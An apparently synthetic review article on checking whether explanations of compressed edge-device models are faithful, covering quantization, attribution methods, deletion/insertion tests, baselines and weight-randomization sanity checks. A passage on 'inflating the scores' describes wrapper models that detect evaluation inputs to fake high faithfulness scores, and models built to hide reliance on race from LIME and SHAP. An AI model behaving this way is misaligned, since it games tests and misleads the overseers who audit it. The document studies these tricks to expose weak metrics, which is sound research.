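# Checking whether explanations match decisions in AI models on edge devices

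## Edge models, their explanations and what checking them means

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on or near the device that collects its data, instead of in a distant data centre. Edge devices include phones, cars, heart monitors and sensors on factory pumps, and they have little memory, power or computing capacity. Many models on these devices come with an explanation method, which accounts for a decision by, for example, colouring the part of a scan that most influenced a diagnosis. Validating an explanation means testing whether it agrees with what the model on the device computes. This is difficult because the model on the device usually differs slightly from the one its developers trained, and because a wrong explanation can look as convincing as a right one.

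### Small hardware

Medicine offers some of the clearest reasons to run a model locally. *Efficient Deep Learning for Medical Imaging* (Nguyen and Hy, 2026) begins with privacy. Researchers have reconstructed faces from MRI scans of the head and matched them to participants with up to 83% accuracy, so sending raw scans to a remote server puts patients' privacy at risk. In robot-assisted surgery or bedside ultrasound, a lag of a few hundred milliseconds can also endanger the patient, and a congested network cannot guarantee a shorter one. Many rural clinics have no dependable connection. For battery-powered sensors, *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) adds the energy needed to stream data all day.

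The smallest edge devices are microcontrollers, single-chip computers that can run for months or years on a small battery. Somvanshi and colleagues give about 128 KB of RAM and 1 MB of flash storage as typical. Flash holds fixed data, such as the program and the model's trained numbers, while RAM has to hold the input and the intermediate results of the computation (*What changes after deployment?*, 2026). In *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026), three small networks needed between 76 and 254 KB of RAM on two microcontrollers, so the largest would need more than the typical 128 KB. Any explanation method has to fit in the remaining memory.

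Average phone memory reached 8.4 GB in December 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone Average DRAM Hits Record 8.4GB in 2025* (2026). This is more than 60,000 times the RAM of that microcontroller. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) puts high-end phones at about 12 GB and entry-level ones at about 4 GB.

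A model's size limits the kinds of explanation it can give. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that Apple's on-device language model has roughly 3 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). By 2026, flagship phones could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Models this size can write out reasons in sentences. *What Survives When You Compress a Recursive Reasoner for the Edge?* (2026) notes that microcontrollers run image networks of 1 to 2 MB but no models capable of reasoning. An explanation on a microcontroller will therefore be a handful of scores or a rule.

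### How a model gets smaller

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 GB at 32 bits per parameter, 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits, according to *Large Models for Small Devices* (Das, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Developers therefore compress models to fit them on edge devices. The reference model is the full-precision model produced by training. The deployed model is the exact model that runs on the device, after compression and conversion to the device's own format.

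Quantization stores each number with fewer bits. Das and colleagues write the usual mapping as q = clip(round(r/S) + Z, q_min, q_max), where r is the original number, S is the step size, Z is the integer that represents zero, and clip keeps the result within the available range. With S = 0.1 and Z = 0, weights of 0.28 and 0.32 both become the integer 3, which the device reads back as 0.3, so the difference between them is lost. Developers can apply the mapping to a trained model, or simulate the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it. Many microcontrollers lack hardware for fractional arithmetic, so they nearly always need integers.

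Pruning removes parts of the network. Das and colleagues formulate it as multiplying the parameters by a mask of zeros and ones, then searching for the mask and remaining weights that minimize error while keeping at most K components. In practice, developers choose what to remove using a ranking that is easy to compute, such as the size of each weight. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unstructured pruning, which zeroes individual weights and usually needs special hardware to gain any speed, from structured pruning, which deletes whole neurons, channels or layers. After structured pruning, an explanation of the reference model may refer to a component that the deployed model no longer has.

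Distillation trains a new, smaller network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher. The student learns from the correct labels and from the teacher's probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a scan shows one tumour type and a 25% chance that it shows another. Some variants also transfer the teacher's intermediate representations, as Maliakkal and colleagues describe. Basic distillation scores the student only on its outputs, so the student can match the teacher's outputs while computing them differently.

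Developers often use all three methods on the same model. *NanoNet* (2026), a classifier of brain tumours in MRI scans, goes through structured pruning, then retraining with the original network as teacher, then conversion to 8-bit integers. An explanation computed on the original network describes a model that differs from the compact one by three changes.

### Kinds of explanation

The most widely used explanations are attributions, which give each input feature or image region a score for its part in the decision. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. About 71% had used attribution, with 16 different techniques among them. Five of those techniques, or close variants, recur throughout the literature on edge devices.

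The simplest method takes the gradient, the slope of the model's score with respect to each input. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a local approximation, because it gives the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the pixel. Grad-CAM applies gradients to image networks at a coarser level. The network's last convolutional layer produces a stack of maps, each marking where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values. The result is a heatmap of the regions that supported the class.

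Integrated gradients compares the input x with a baseline x′, a stand-in for "nothing there" such as a black image. The method walks in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradient on the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores φᵢ add up to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output to be explained. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show how much the scores depend on the baseline. Their example is a model that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁x₂, at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets a score of ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1, and both results are correct because they explain changes from different baselines.

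LIME and KernelSHAP, a common form of SHAP, need only the ability to run the model, not its gradients. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. SHAP, which is based on game theory, adds features one at a time, measures how much the output changes with each addition, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. Because d features have 2ᵈ possible subsets, practical versions such as KernelSHAP use a sample of them. They also need a way to represent absent features, which raises the baseline problem again.

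With so many choices, it is not surprising that explanations disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is harmless, as the two baselines show, but a user who sees only one heatmap cannot tell which comparison it is based on.

Attribution methods explain a decision in terms of the model's inputs. Other methods look inside the network for patterns of activity that correspond to a concept a person can name, such as fur or a crack in a casing. Researchers favour these concept-based explanations more than practitioners do. Moshkovitz and colleagues counted 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 31% were on concept-based explanations and 18% on attribution.

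Language models can also write explanations of their own answers, called self-explanations. The same network produces the answer and the explanation, and compression alters both, which is why *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) tests self-explanations from quantized models. Finally, some models need no separate explanation method because a person can read the model itself. Vermesan, Piuri and colleagues list linear regression, decision trees and rules among these models in *Explainability and Interpretability Concepts for Edge AI Systems*.

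### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Faithfulness, plausibility and stability are largely separate qualities of a good explanation. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects what caused the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept confusing the two. Stability means that a small change to the input that barely affects the output should barely affect the explanation. Sarpong and Commey state a strict form of stability, in which the distance between two explanations may never exceed some fixed multiple of the distance between the two inputs. Plain gradients fail that condition in practice.

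An explanation can easily be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, comments on a model's decisions. The generator learns to produce what a sensible person would say, but its sentences aren't tied to the model's computation, and it could offer a different sensible reason after a trivial change to the input. They worry that a judge could read such an explanation next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and take it for the model's actual reasoning. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) similarly defines plausibility for language models as coherence with human reasoning, which fluent text achieves rather easily.

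Wang and colleagues recount the standard example of faithfulness without plausibility, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A heatmap that highlighted the snow and not the animal would look absurd to a zoologist, but it would correctly show what the classifier used.

A faithful explanation can also be unstable. For example, a monitor might output the higher of two temperature readings. If the sensors read 80.1 and 80.0 degrees, the first sets the output; if they read 80.0 and 80.1, the second does. The output is the same and the inputs have hardly changed, but the correct explanation has switched from one sensor to the other. Jacovi and Goldberg list among the field's working assumptions that similar inputs with similar outputs must have similar explanations. The monitor violates that assumption, so a stability test can reject a faithful explanation when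 the model abruptly changes which inputs it relies on.

Stability alone is of very little use. A routine that highlights the top left corner of every image is perfectly stable, but its explanations are unconvincing and have no connection to the model.

Validation is meant to test faithfulness, which people cannot judge just by looking at an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. Yet in a small survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents had checked explanations against expert knowledge, which measures plausibility, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. The paper also reports that 44.1% named not knowing how to check an explanation's quality as a main difficulty.

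Checks of faithfulness therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies, each of which rests on its own assumptions and may be sensitive to a different aspect of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a yes-or-no verdict is too strict a standard. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses something, and it is more useful to ask whether it is faithful enough, for which inputs and for which task. A faithful explanation may still be too coarse to help anyone, as with "The network responded to the pixels."

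### Faithful to which model?

All of these definitions refer to "the model", which for an edge device could mean either the reference model or the deployed model. An engineer looking for flaws in the training data may reasonably want an explanation of the reference model. A technician who wants to know why an alarm went off needs an explanation of the deployed model, because that model made the decision. Vermesan and colleagues accordingly place explanation after deployment in their workflow and apply it to the deployed model.

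Developers can easily end up explaining the reference model instead of the one on the device. Rounding turns a smooth function into a staircase with zero slope on every step, so a developer who wants gradients has good reason to compute them on the reference model. The resulting heatmap may then accompany decisions of a network that did not produce it. Similar accuracy is only weak evidence that the two models decide in the same way. Das and colleagues found a compressed and retrained language model that still scored 71% on a set of yes-or-no questions while giving the same answer to 97% of them. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) compares Grad-CAM and LIME explanations before and after quantization because accuracy can miss a change in what a model relies on. Validation therefore has to start by specifying which model is being tested, and a test on the reference model counts as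 evidence about the device only if a further argument connects the two.

A detector small enough to work out by hand makes the problem concrete. It watches an electric motor through three inputs: vibration v, temperature t and current c. Each is 1 if the reading is above its normal limit and 0 if it is not. The reference model computes the score

4v + 2t + c

and raises an alarm at 4 or more. The compressed version on the device computes

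3v + 3t + c

with the same threshold. A very crude quantization could have done this, with one bit per weight to choose between the values 1 and 3: the 4 drops to 3, the 1 stays as it is, and the 2, exactly halfway, rounds up.

When all three readings are high, the reference model scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 and the deployed model scores 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. Both raise the alarm, and a technician who sees only the score cannot tell which formula produced it.

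## Tests that remove or restore inputs

Suppose an attribution for the motor detector ranks vibration first, temperature second and current third. One way to check this ranking is to remove the vibration reading and see how the alarm score changes. If the score collapses, the ranking looks right, but if it barely moves, something is wrong. Removal tests measure this effect: they delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, or add them back to an empty input, and record how the output changes.

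These tests only require running the model, so a tester can apply them to the deployed model itself, even when its rounded arithmetic gives no usable gradients. However, each test takes many runs, and the result depends heavily on seemingly minor technical choices.

### Deletion, insertion and the perturbation curve

Nobody can literally remove an input, because the detector's formula needs some number for v, so the tester puts a baseline value in its place. Let u list the inputs from most to least important according to the explanation, and let Π(x, u₁…uᵢ) be the input x with the first i of them at their baseline values. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, define the deletion score as

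Deletion = Σᵢ f(Π(x, u₁…uᵢ)), for i = 1 to d

where f is the model's score for the decision and d is the number of inputs. A low total is good, because it means that the score fell quickly once the top-ranked inputs went. Insertion starts with every input at its baseline, restores them in the same order and adds up the scores in the same way, so a high total is good. Many testers instead plot the score against the share of inputs removed and take the area under the curve. For a given input and baseline, that area ranks explanations exactly as the sum does.

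The motor's reference model is 4v + 2t + c. With all three readings at 1 and a baseline of zero, removing v, t and c in that order lowers the score from 7 to 3, 1 and then 0. The straight lines joining these points have average heights of 5, 2 and 0.5, and the area under the curve is the mean of these, 2.5. The reverse order gives scores of 7, 6, 4 and 0, and an area of 4.5. A smaller area is better when removing inputs, and no order gives a smaller one than v, t, c, which ranks vibration first. This order also does better than its reverse on insertion, where a larger area is better. Restoring v, t and c gives scores of 0, 4, 6 and 7, and an area of 4.5, against 2.5 for the reverse order.

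The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, measures the drop instead of what remains. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed this kind of test for images because they wanted something more objective than a person's opinion of a heatmap. One of their examples is a heatmap that covers the whole of a handwritten 3. It looks sensible, but it does not show what separates the 3 from an 8. The formula, as Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, write it, is

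AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩, for k = 1 to L

where x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, L is the number of replacements and the angle brackets mean the average over all test images. For the motor, the drops after each step are 4, 6 and 7, so the AOPC is 17/4 = 4.25. The reverse order gives (1 + 3 + 7)/4 = 2.75. Testers can also remove the least relevant inputs first, in which case the output should hold up and a low AOPC is good.

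Samek and colleagues compared three heatmap methods on three large image collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) performed best. It passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. Later comparisons ranked LRP lower. Several members of the team had helped invent LRP, though that does not make their result wrong.

### Removing words, and retraining

For text, the usual measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Let R be the set of words that the explanation picks out, and s the model's probability for the class it predicted. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the standard definitions:

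comprehensiveness = s(all words) − s(all words except R)

sufficiency = s(all words) − s(only the words in R)

High comprehensiveness is good, because the model loses confidence without the chosen words. Low sufficiency is good, because those words alone keep the confidence up. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law Applies to NLP’s Explanation Benchmarks*, illustrate both with a two-sentence film review, which a model rates as positive with confidence 0.7. The explanation highlights "like", "acting", "is" and "great". Without them the confidence is 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. With only those four words it is 0.8, so sufficiency is −0.1, slightly better than a perfect match. (Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, which is worth checking before comparing numbers across papers.)

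RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) also trains a new network. As Tomsett and colleagues describe it, the tester computes heatmaps for the training images, replaces the most relevant pixels in each image, and trains a network with the same structure and starting weights on the altered images. If the heatmaps marked the right pixels, the new network should be much less accurate. The replaced pixels are no longer unfamiliar to the network, because it has trained on images that contain them.

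Hsia and colleagues object that ROAR tests a retrained network instead of the one being explained. Suppose that motor faults usually raise vibration and temperature together. If a developer deletes vibration from all the training records, a retrained detector can put more weight on temperature and lose little accuracy. ROAR would then suggest that vibration hardly matters. That would be true of the data but false of the existing detector, which gives vibration the most weight. ROAR also scores an attribution method as a whole, so it cannot check the heatmap for a particular alarm.

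A subtler fault is that the shape of the removed area can give away the answer. For example, a model can still recognize a bird from a bird-shaped hole. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues) describes how this leak led other researchers to a variant, ROAD, that skips the retraining and fills the holes with noisy estimates of the missing pixels.

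### The choice of baseline

Zero was easy to justify as the motor's baseline because it stands for a normal reading. Another common baseline is each input's average. Suppose this motor is old and shakes nearly all the time, so v has averaged 0.9 over the past month while t and c have averaged 0.2. Replacing v with its average lowers the score by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. Replacing t lowers it by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and replacing c lowers it by 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so temperature now ranks first and vibration last.

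| Order of removal | Scores, zero baseline | Area | Scores, average baseline | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v, t, c | 7, 3, 1, 0 | 2.50 | 7, 6.6, 5.0, 4.2 | 5.73 |
| t, c, v | 7, 5, 4, 0 | 4.17 | 7, 5.4, 4.6, 4.2 | 5.20 |
| c, t, v | 7, 6, 4, 0 | 4.50 | 7, 6.2, 4.6, 4.2 | 5.47 |

With the average baseline, the ranking that did worst in the zero column beats the one that did best there. Both columns are correct, but they make different comparisons. The zero baseline compares the motor with a healthy one, while the average baseline compares it with its own usual state, in which heavy vibration is normal. A tester who computes an attribution against one baseline and checks it against the other can therefore reject a correct explanation.

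Picard and colleagues found the same effect in a real network. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Their deletion and insertion experiments used 11 baselines, which added noise, filled in a single value such as zero or the average, blurred or shuffled neighbouring pixels, or altered the image's frequencies. The ranking of the methods under deletion changed greatly with the baseline, so a developer could choose a baseline that favours a preferred method. Insertion gave much steadier rankings, but the reason for that stability was itself a problem.

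Picard and colleagues prove that the problem occurs even in linear models, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b, so it does not come from the complexity of neural networks. With a zero baseline, removing input i subtracts wᵢxᵢ from the score, so removing inputs in descending order of wᵢxᵢ lowers the score fastest. Integrated gradients ranks the inputs in this order, as does occlusion, which removes one input at a time and records the drop.

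If the tester adds random noise between 0 and 1 to an input instead of setting it to zero, the expected change is ½wᵢ, whatever the value of xᵢ, so the best order depends only on the weights. The paper concludes that plain gradients are optimal here, but its proof appears to have a sign error. Noise that is positive on average raises the score wherever the weight is positive, so reversing the gradient ranking gives the lowest deletion score. The best ranking still changes with the baseline, which is the paper's main point.

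The two rankings differ for a motor with normal vibration and high temperature and current, (0, 1, 1). Ranking by weight puts vibration first, but ranking by contribution relative to zero puts it last because a reading of zero contributes nothing.

### Unnatural inputs

A photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey is unlike anything in a typical training set. If the network's confidence falls, it may have lost evidence, or it may handle grey patches badly. The same problem arises with the motor. Its sensors report only 0 or 1, so a vibration reading of 0.9 can never occur, and the detector's response to 0.9 is irrelevant to any real alarm.

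Hase, Xie and Bansal, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual complaint about grey patches should be more precise. For any one trained model, they point out, replacing the inputs clearly caused the drop. The problem is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike any in training, the output depends partly on the random numbers that training started from and on settings the designer chose.

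One example is a language model trained to rate single words as positive or negative. The tester removes a word by replacing it with a special mask symbol. Every importance score then compares the model's rating of the word with its rating of the mask symbol, which it never learned to rate because the symbol never appeared in that training.

They also measured how much the method of removing words affects accuracy. They trained ten copies each of two language models on two text-classification tasks, then compared five methods of removing a random 20, 50 or 80% of the words. Because each method removed the same words, any difference in accuracy had to come from the method. Replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than replacing them with the mask symbol. Averaging over plausible substitutes from another language model, a supposedly more natural method,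 was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

This also explains the steady insertion rankings. Picard and colleagues measured how unnatural each altered image was by its distance, inside the network, from the nearest familiar image. Insertion begins with an all-baseline image, and 80% of its score came from images far from anything familiar. Deletion begins with the intact photograph, and most of its score came from fairly natural images. An attribution method can therefore do well at insertion by restoring the pixels that most quickly reduce this distance, even if those pixels were not behind the original decision.

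When Picard and colleagues gave a network blank images made only of baseline values, it confidently predicted a class for most of the baselines. They also found a trade-off among existing baselines, since those that removed more information produced stranger images.

A generative model can fill the gap with something realistic, but the test can still fail. Consider the classifier that recognized huskies by the snow. When the test removes the snow, the generative model uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with more snow, so the classifier's confidence does not change. A correct explanation then gets a very poor deletion score.

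### Inflating the scores

If a score depends on inputs that no user will supply, someone can change the score without changing anything a user will see. Hsia and colleagues did this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They put a small classifier in front of the original model and trained it to recognize whether a text was an ordinary document, only the highlighted words of one, or a document with those words removed. Ordinary documents still went to the original model. For the highlighted words alone, the system returned full confidence in the predicted class, and for documents without them it returned zero confidence.

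On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of explanations based on attention (the weights a language model gives to different words while reading) rose from 0.18 to 0.89. For integrated gradients on a question-answering task, it rose from 0.03 to 0.73. The predictions on ordinary documents did not change, and the explanations were nearly identical. Even the comprehensiveness of explanations that highlighted words at random rose from 0.01 to 0.65 on the film reviews, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without manipulation.

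A supplier who has to meet a minimum comprehensiveness score could ship such a wrapper, and a buyer who looked only at the scores would be impressed. For an image model, the wrapper could probably detect the test by counting grey pixels. A developer acting in good faith may also push a model in the same direction without noticing, by tuning it against the metric. A removal score is therefore weak evidence when the party being tested controls the model and knows exactly how the tester removes inputs.

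Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a proposed safeguard that scores explanations with a separate model trained on randomly masked inputs. An explanation method can encode the predicted label in its choice of which words to highlight. The separate model can then recover the label from that choice, so the explanation scores well even though the highlighted words don't explain the prediction.

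### Metrics that disagree

Even with one model and an honest tester, different removal metrics rank explanations differently. Tomsett and colleagues tested four attribution methods on a small image classifier, using as a control an edge detector, which outlines objects in a picture without using the network. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, the edge detector scored poorly, as it should. When they removed the least relevant first, it scored among the best, because edge detectors give low importance to large areas of flat colour, and replacing these with an average colour destroys little information. The top-ranked method also changed when they replaced removed pixels with a random colour instead of the average one.

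They then checked whether a metric ranked the methods the same way from one image to the next. On their scale, 1 means the same ranking every time and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The highest value was 0.48, and values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. This is a problem when explaining a single alarm, because the method with the best average score may well have given the worst heatmap for that alarm.

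Duan and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale, with eight attribution methods, six network designs, four image collections and both orders of removal. They counted two rankings as strongly correlated if the correlation was above 0.8. Rankings stayed strongly correlated in only 2 of 18 comparisons when the network changed, and in 5 of 18 when the image collection changed. None of the nine comparisons between removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first showed a strong correlation. Switching to ROAD did not help. Rankings stayed nearly constant across training stages of the same network, which is mildly encouraging for models that get routine updates. However, compression changes a model more than a few extra rounds of training do, and the experiment did not cover compressed copies.

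These tests are no more reliable on sensor readings and other tabular data. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) took a simple model whose correct explanations they knew and shuffled a growing share of those explanations among the records. A sound metric should give steadily worse scores as the share grows. A version of deletion that tracks the model's performance over the whole dataset as inputs are disturbed in order of importance did this, but PGI, which randomly disturbs the k most important inputs and averages the change in output, did not. Testers have no theoretical basis for choosing k, yet on a dataset of spam emails the choice changed which explanation scored best under PGI: one led up to k = 11, another from 12 to 41, and a third after that.

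Some tests for language models have a flaw in how they choose which words to keep. They keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score, so an attribution method can do better just by giving higher scores, as Huang and Chan (2026) noticed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. For example, if method A scores the words in a four-word sentence 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the test keeps three words on average. If method B scores them 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, it keeps 2.3. Both methods rank the words in the same order, but A will usually look better on sufficiency because more of the sentence is left intact. This can be fixed by raising each method's scores to a power that makes the expected number of retained words equal. In this example, squaring A's scores gives B's, so the difference disappears.

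Other disagreements would remain even with perfect measurement. Imagine a fire alarm with two smoke sensors, a and b, and a heat sensor, h, that computes the score 0.6 × max(a, b) + 0.4h. All three sensors read 1, so the score is 1. Keeping only a gives 0.6 and keeping only h gives 0.4, so a is the better single-sensor explanation by sufficiency. Removing a changes nothing because b still reads 1, while removing h lowers the score by 0.4, so h is better by comprehensiveness. Both results are correct because sufficiency measures what a sensor can do alone, while comprehensiveness measures what the system loses without it.

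A further measure, infidelity, takes the sizes of the scores into account as well as their order. If φ is the list of attribution scores and the tester lowers the inputs by random amounts I, then

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

which is the average squared gap between the predicted drop and the real one. For the motor's reference model, scores of (4, 2, 1) have an infidelity of zero. Scores of (40, 20, 10) do just as well on deletion, since the order is the same, but predict a drop of 40 where the real one is 4.

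Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each reverse the ranking given by another. They argue that "faithful" doesn't specify which comparisons to make, which response counts in the explanation's favour, or how to combine the results, so the intended use has to settle these choices. Their case study is the notice in which a US lender must list its principal reasons for refusing credit. The law and the form of the notice settle some of the choices in one bank's procedure but leave others without a justification.

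The right baseline seems to depend on which comparison the user needs. A technician responding to an alarm wants to know how the motor differs from a healthy one, so the test should use the zero baseline. An engineer asking why an old motor is worse than last month should use that motor's averages from last month. The tester needs to record the choice of baseline before seeing the scores.

### Repairs

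Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate baseline for each network. They search for an image that brings the activity just before the network's last layer to zero, so that the last layer receives no signal. This addresses the problem of a network responding to a blank image as if it had content. The new baseline removed information more effectively than existing ones and was closer to the kind of images the network was trained on, though still somewhat unlike them. However, the search may not find the best image, and it normally relies on gradients, which a quantized network may not supply. The reference model and the deployed model would also have different baselines, so it would be hard to tell whether a gap between their scores came from the explanations or from the baselines.

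A simpler proposal is to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, in the hope that their dependence on the baseline cancels out. Picard and colleagues tried this with 12 attribution methods and 10 baselines, and the methods' rankings still changed with the baseline.

Hase and colleagues instead change how the model is trained. They add a copy of every training example with most of its words masked at random, so that the model becomes familiar with masked text. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets and nearly erased the differences between ways of removing words. It also lowered many of the explanations' scores. For explanations found by random search on one question-answering task, comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6 on a scale of 100, which suggests that much of the original score came from the model's reaction to strange text. Of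 the available repairs, this one addresses the cause most directly, though Hase and colleagues do not promise that it removes all the effects of the random starting point. A developer has to apply it before the model ships, so it can't help with testing a device that is already in a clinic.

Reporting several metrics, as Tomsett and colleagues recommend, takes less work. If an explanation does well with different baselines and in both orders of removal, its success is less likely to result from one particular setting. If the metrics conflict, the reader can see that they do. Duan and colleagues pool the rankings from 26 combinations of network, image collection and removal order into one overall ranking. Multiplying the gradient by the input came first, integrated gradients second and LRP fifth of eight. This ranking helps a developer choose a method to start with, but it doesn't show whether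 a particular heatmap from a particular device is reliable. Pooling also does not cancel an error that all the settings share.

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) do not use removal at all. They point out that some removal tests and some attribution methods perform nearly the same calculation. For example, a test that measures how well a linear formula fits the model's outputs on altered inputs will favour LIME by construction.

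AXE is an alternative that uses only real records. For each decision, it takes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, finds the past records most similar on those inputs alone, and predicts the model's decision from its decisions on those records. Explanations score well if these predictions are usually right. On an edge device, AXE needs only a log of inputs and decisions, so a tester can run it on the deployed model without gradients or artificial inputs.

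Rawal and colleagues tested AXE, PGI and PGI's counterpart for unimportant inputs on models built to mislead explanation methods. The models based their decisions on a protected characteristic such as race, but did not use it on the altered inputs that LIME or SHAP generate, so the explanations attributed the decisions to something harmless. AXE scored the accurate explanation higher in all ten set-ups, while PGI failed to do so in three and its counterpart in seven.

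That is a real advance against this kind of deception, although the experiments covered only tabular data, and finding similar records is much harder with photographs. The bigger limitation is that AXE measures whether an input predicts the decision, which an input can do without causing it. For example, a detector might raise the alarm on vibration alone, on a motor that runs hot whenever it vibrates and never otherwise. Past records with the same temperature would all have the same decision, and so would past records with the same vibration. An explanation that names temperature, which the detector ignores, would therefore get the same perfect score as the correct one.

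## Tests with a known right answer

If a detector's formula uses only vibration to raise the alarm, an explanation that cites temperature is clearly wrong. Nobody can read a large network this way, so there is no known right answer to check a removal score against. Testers therefore create cases in which they know beforehand what a faithful explanation must show. They can destroy what a network has learned, which should change the explanation. They can also plant a feature that decides the label, or build a model whose real reasons are hidden, and check whether the explanation identifies that feature or those reasons.

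### Scrambling weights and labels

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its heatmaps should differ from those of the trained network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used this to test heatmap methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers, then worked back through the network until all its weights were random. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 steps. At each step they recomputed the heatmap and compared it with the original, using rank correlation and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch.

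Their second test trains the network on shuffled labels. A large network can memorize these labels, and theirs reached over 95% accuracy on the training images while doing no better than chance on new ones. If the heatmap of a CT scan stays the same when the model is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient and sets negative values to zero as the signal travels back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive pictures. Those pictures hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they were strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation picture by a Grad-CAM heatmap, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work in which guided backpropagation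 partly reconstructs the input image, so a photograph of a bird produces a bird-shaped heatmap whatever the network has learned.

For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the test result depended on whether the comparison kept the plus and minus signs. In the motor example, normal vibration with high temperature and current gives readings of (0, 1, 1). Multiplying these by the reference weights (4, 2, 1) gives scores of (0, 2, 1), while random weights of (−2, −3, 2) give (0, −3, 2). The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 1 if the tester ignores the signs, but −0.5 if the tester keeps them. Vibration scores zero whatever the weights, because its reading is zero. Similarly, the outline of a bird stayed visible in the explanations after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, although the signed correlation fell to zero almost at once.

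*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of this multiplication. Leaving it out of integrated gradients nearly halved the SSIM between the trained and scrambled networks' heatmaps. On text, the scores changed as they should with or without the multiplication. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers. The method scores each number, and a word's positive and negative scores largely cancel when the method adds them up.

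On an edge device, the weight test can also show that an explanation describes the wrong model. Suppose the motor's alarm comes with scores of (4, 2, 1), which the developer computed from the reference model. If the tester replaces the deployed weights (3, 3, 1) with random integers and the scores stay the same, the scores cannot describe the model on the device.

### Disputes over the verdict

Guided backpropagation may have failed partly because of the test images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A random network may well respond mostly to the digit, which the trained network should also rely on, so similar heatmaps from the two networks are weak evidence about the method.

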